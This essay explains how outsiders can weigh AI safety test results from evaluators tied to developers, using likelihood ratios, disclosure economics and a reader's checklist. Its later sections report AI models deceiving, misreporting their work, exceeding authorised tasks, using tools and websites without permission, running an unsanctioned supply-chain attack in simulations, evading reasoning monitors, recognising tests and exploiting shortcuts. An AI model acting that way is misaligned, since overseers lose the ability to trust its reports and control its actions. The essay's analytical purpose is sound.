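Outsiders who cannot repeat a doubtful safety test or review its evidence have to decide how far to believe its result. They can use probability theory, although they will usually have to guess some of the inputs. "Related party" has its wider sense here, which includes affiliates, the developer's own staff, and any evaluator that depends on the developer for money or access.

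### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. An evaluator with no ties to the developer then runs a test that passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe, and 720 of those would pass. The other 200 would be unsafe, and 40 of those would pass. Unsafe models would make up 40 of the 760 passes, so a pass lowers the chance that this model is unsafe to about 5.3%. Unsafe models would make up 160 of the 240 fails, so a fail raises the chance to about 66.7%.

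The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. For a pass, the ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22, and for a fail it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Here the odds start at 1 to 4, so a fail raises them to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1.

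Now suppose that the developer owns the evaluator, which reports half of all fails as passes. Of the 160 unsafe models that would have failed, 80 now pass, and so do 40 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 880 models that pass, 120 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only to about 13.6%. The remaining fails are 80 unsafe models and 40 safe ones, so a fail still raises that chance to 66.7%.

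As with rating shopping, a developer can get a similar effect from honest evaluators by commissioning three independent tests and publishing only a passing result. An unsafe model has about a 49% chance of passing at least one test, and a safe model almost always does. After a reported pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is therefore about 10.9%. With ten tests it would be 18.2%, and with fifty it would be almost back to the initial 20%. These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are unrelated.

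If a developer commissions one test of each model and hides half of the fails at random, but never alters a result, a published pass is as strong evidence as it would be if every result were published, because hiding fails doesn't change which models pass. If no result is published, readers who know that the test took place, and that the developer would have published a pass, can infer that the model failed.

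| What the reader sees | Probability if the model is unsafe | Probability if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is unsafe, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, independent test | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5.3% |
| Fail, independent test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 66.7% |
| Pass, half of fails softened | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 13.6% |
| Fail, half of fails softened | 40% | 5% | 8 | 66.7% |
| Any pass from three tests | 48.8% | 99.9% | 0.49 | 10.9% |
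| Pass, half of fails withheld | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5.3% |
| Silence after a known test, half of fails withheld | 40% | 5% | 8 | 66.7% |

Silence is weaker evidence of a problem when it could have an innocent cause. If 10% of passes also never appear, perhaps because the evaluator ran out of time, silence raises the chance to 42.9%. If every pass appears but readers see only a 50% chance that anyone ran the test, silence raises it to 25%. A company could leave METR's Frontier Risk Report without an announcement, so readers could not tell from its absence whether it had been tested.

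### The asymmetric discount

An evaluator under the developer's influence has a reason to turn fails into passes, but not the reverse. Its results therefore deserve less weight when they are what the developer wanted, and close to full weight when they are not.

A reader who becomes more worried about a model because a funded evaluator passed it is discounting the result too much. Even if the evaluator reported every fail as a pass, a pass would leave the chance at 20%, where it began.

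A fail from a related evaluator is exactly as strong evidence as an independent fail only if the evaluator softens the same share of fails for safe and unsafe models. False alarms may be easier to argue away because less evidence supports them. If the evaluator softened 80% of the fails for safe models and 40% for unsafe ones, a fail it left unsoftened would raise the chance that the model is unsafe to 85.7%, more than an independent fail would. But a developer might push back hardest on fails that reveal real dangers. If the evaluator softened 20% of the fails for safe models and 60% for unsafe ones, an unsoftened fail would raise that chance only to 50%.

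The share of fails that an evaluator softens is the hardest number to find, and nobody has measured it for AI. A reader can instead work out how much softening would change a decision. Suppose that a hospital will use a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 10%. A pass from an independent evaluator is enough, but a pass from a related party is enough only if that party softens less than about 26% of fails. The hospital therefore only has to judge whether the share is below that threshold.

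Other industries suggest how large the bias could be. If bias explained the whole gap between sponsored and unsponsored studies in Cochrane's review of medical research, it would be equivalent to softening about 27% of unfavourable results, assuming half of unsponsored studies are favourable. The airborne-particle readings in Gujarat imply about 88%. Both figures are above the hospital's limit, the first only slightly.

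### What economists know about selective disclosure

Economists have long studied how people should interpret evidence that an interested party chooses to show them. One idea is that people should draw sceptical conclusions when the party stays silent about something. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces this idea to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom.

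In theory, hiding a bad result is pointless because of what economists call unraveling. Suppose ten developers have test scores from 1 to 10, one each, and can prove them. The developer with a 10 publishes. Readers then expect a silent developer to have a 5, the average of the remaining scores, so the developer with a 9 publishes too, and then the one with an 8. This continues until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

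Unraveling happens only if readers know that each developer has a score. If some developers never ran the test, one that withholds a bad score can be mistaken for one of them. Research on this problem goes back to a 1985 paper by Dye.

It is also hard to prove that no results are missing. In the model in Lou's *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), a sender can prove each result it discloses but cannot prove that it has disclosed them all. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits to one public experiment and can then run more in private, revealing only the helpful ones. They find that this damages the sender's credibility only if the audience is unsure how many extra experiments the sender could run. If everyone knows the maximum is five, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing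 by running five, even useless ones, and publishing them all. It cannot do this without a known maximum.

Their work also suggests that suspicion is most warranted when a published result is borderline. In a version of their example, a buyer orders nothing if the chance that a product is good is below a third, two units if it is between a third and two thirds, and three units if it is higher. If a public test leads the buyer to put that chance at one half, the seller gains by testing again in secret and revealing only good results. If the buyer puts it at three quarters, the seller already has the largest order and no reason to test further. By the same logic, a developer with a borderline published result has more reason to run further tests in private than one whose result is already good enough for release.

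A public register of planned tests would help, if someone enforced it. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 clinical trials with results due to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. They add that falsifying results is less common than hiding or delaying them, and usually brings harsher penalties. If AI is similar, missing evaluations are a bigger concern than altered ones.

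Laboratory experiments show that people allow for selection, but not enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had senders try to persuade receivers with genuine evidence. Senders could show at most one or three pieces, depending on the version. In some versions they had only that many, and in others they could choose from 10 or 50. Senders with more to choose from showed more flattering evidence. Receivers knew how many pieces the sender had and were more sceptical when there were more, but their guesses were still too optimistic in every version. Readers of a system card seldom know how many tests the developer ran, so they probably find it even harder to allow for selection.

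A minority of senders held back flattering evidence when it would have misled the receiver, even though they had an incentive to show it. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". Some evaluators may be like this, in which case a discount based only on their incentives would be too large.

The experiment also suggests that a law requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of results does little when they can choose from a much larger pool, because they were already showing that many without the rule. The European rule that issuers must publish two credit ratings has the same weakness.

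Partial disclosure can mislead readers too. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders with two facts to disclose revealed more bad news than senders with one. They expected that revealing only one fact would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but it did not. Readers of a system card that reported a model's biology results but omitted its hacking results might likewise not become more suspicious.

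A long report that includes a few bad results may still be incomplete. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender who chooses which data to disclose does about as well as possible by making a somewhat inflated claim and supporting it with a large body of data that looks the way honest data would if the claim were true. The sender leaves in some disappointing results because honest data normally include them. The best protection is high-quality evidence, meaning results that an unsafe model would be very unlikely to produce.

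Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), however, show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selected evidence can be more informative than a random sample when readers expect the selection, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a safety score has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of three such scores will be about 8.5 points too high on average, but its standard deviation will be only about 7.5 points. A reader who knows that it is the best of three can subtract 8.5 and get a more precise estimate than one random score would give. Developers should therefore disclose the number of tests even if they publish only one result, because readers who don't know about the selection will be misled.

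Another remedy is to hear from parties with opposite interests. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* describes a model of a trial in which, when both sides produce evidence, the jury reaches the decision it would have made with full information. An evaluator tied to OpenAI and another tied to Anthropic could be more useful together than either alone, because each would have a reason to publish what the other left out. Both would need access to the same AI model, but developers rarely give access to anyone close to a rival.

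### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because of its own safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* gives the example of using outside tools and services without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

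No evaluator is more closely related to a developer than the developer itself, so a pass from the same tests would have deserved much less weight. The fail deserves close to full weight because it went against OpenAI's interests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual event for software developers and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

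Jackson expects some people to claim that OpenAI did this to "juice" interest from investors and the public, but doubts it, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. It is more plausible that OpenAI wanted to look responsible. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. But giving up a major release is a large sacrifice to make just to look careful, and OpenAI could have postponed it without saying that the model was deceptive.

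OpenAI's finding also has some outside support. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation. The result makes OpenAI's finding about the next version more believable but does not confirm it, because the institute tested a different model.

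One published fail is only a weak reason to trust OpenAI's passes more. It shows that OpenAI doesn't suppress every bad result, but an organisation that softened half of its fails would still publish the other half as fails. The case for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has to rest on evidence about that model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which would be a better reason for trust if outsiders could see that evidence.

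The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra contains results both favorable and unfavorable to OpenAI. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first result deserves less weight, and the other two are largely credible, even though OpenAI reported all three.

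### When bad news serves the party that reports it

Which result to discount more depends on what the related party wanted, and it may not have wanted a pass. An evaluator that belongs to a rival might turn passes into fails. If it did so with half of all passes in the worked example, a fail would raise the chance only to 29%, while a pass would still lower it to 5.3%, as much as a pass from an unbiased evaluator.

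Developers may also want their models to look powerful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, calls it the company's most capable broadly deployed model and the first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. That is a warning, but it may also attract customers who want to find flaws in their own systems. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman has accused Anthropic of this over its Claude Mythos model. (Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his accusation deserves a discount as well.)

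Readers should separate findings about what a model can do from findings about whether it follows instructions. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its work, so the GPT-6.1 Astra finding had little promotional value. A warning about hacking ability has more promotional value, but it also meant OpenAI had to strengthen its protections before the release.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. For example, an evaluator who has warned about AI for years may lean towards alarming findings without gaining anything from them. If readers can't tell which way an evaluator leans, they should discount both its passes and its fails, and rely more on evidence they can check.

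### A checklist for readers

Few readers will calculate likelihood ratios, but five questions cover most of what would go into them.

- Who chose the test? This includes the subject, the tools, the computing budget and the number of other tests that the developer commissioned. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If the developer made these choices, a favourable result supports only a narrow claim about the conditions of the test.
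- Who saw it beforehand? A developer that has the questions can train on them, and a model may recognise a test even if nobody leaked it. Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 knew it was facing an alignment test in 52% of samples from one experiment, according to the same playbook.
- Who could stop publication? If the developer could, a published pass may be one of several results, and readers should look for an earlier announcement of the test and ask about any that never appeared. They should also check whether the evaluator was free to report that it had too little evidence. Kalkar and colleagues recommend allowing this as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot secure a pass by withholding information.
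- Do raw results or a holdout set exist? METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and disqualified those in which the model had exploited shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers who have only a headline score cannot make such a correction, or know that one is necessary.
- Has anyone unconnected repeated it? Epoch's retest of o3 was valuable for this reason, even though OpenAI had funded Epoch. In the worked example, a pass from the evaluator that softens half its fails leaves a 13.6% chance that the model is unsafe. If an unconnected evaluator with different blind spots then passes the model too, the chance falls to about 3.4%, and if it fails the model, the chance rises to about 56%. The public conflict-of-interest registers that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make it easier to tell who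 is unconnected.
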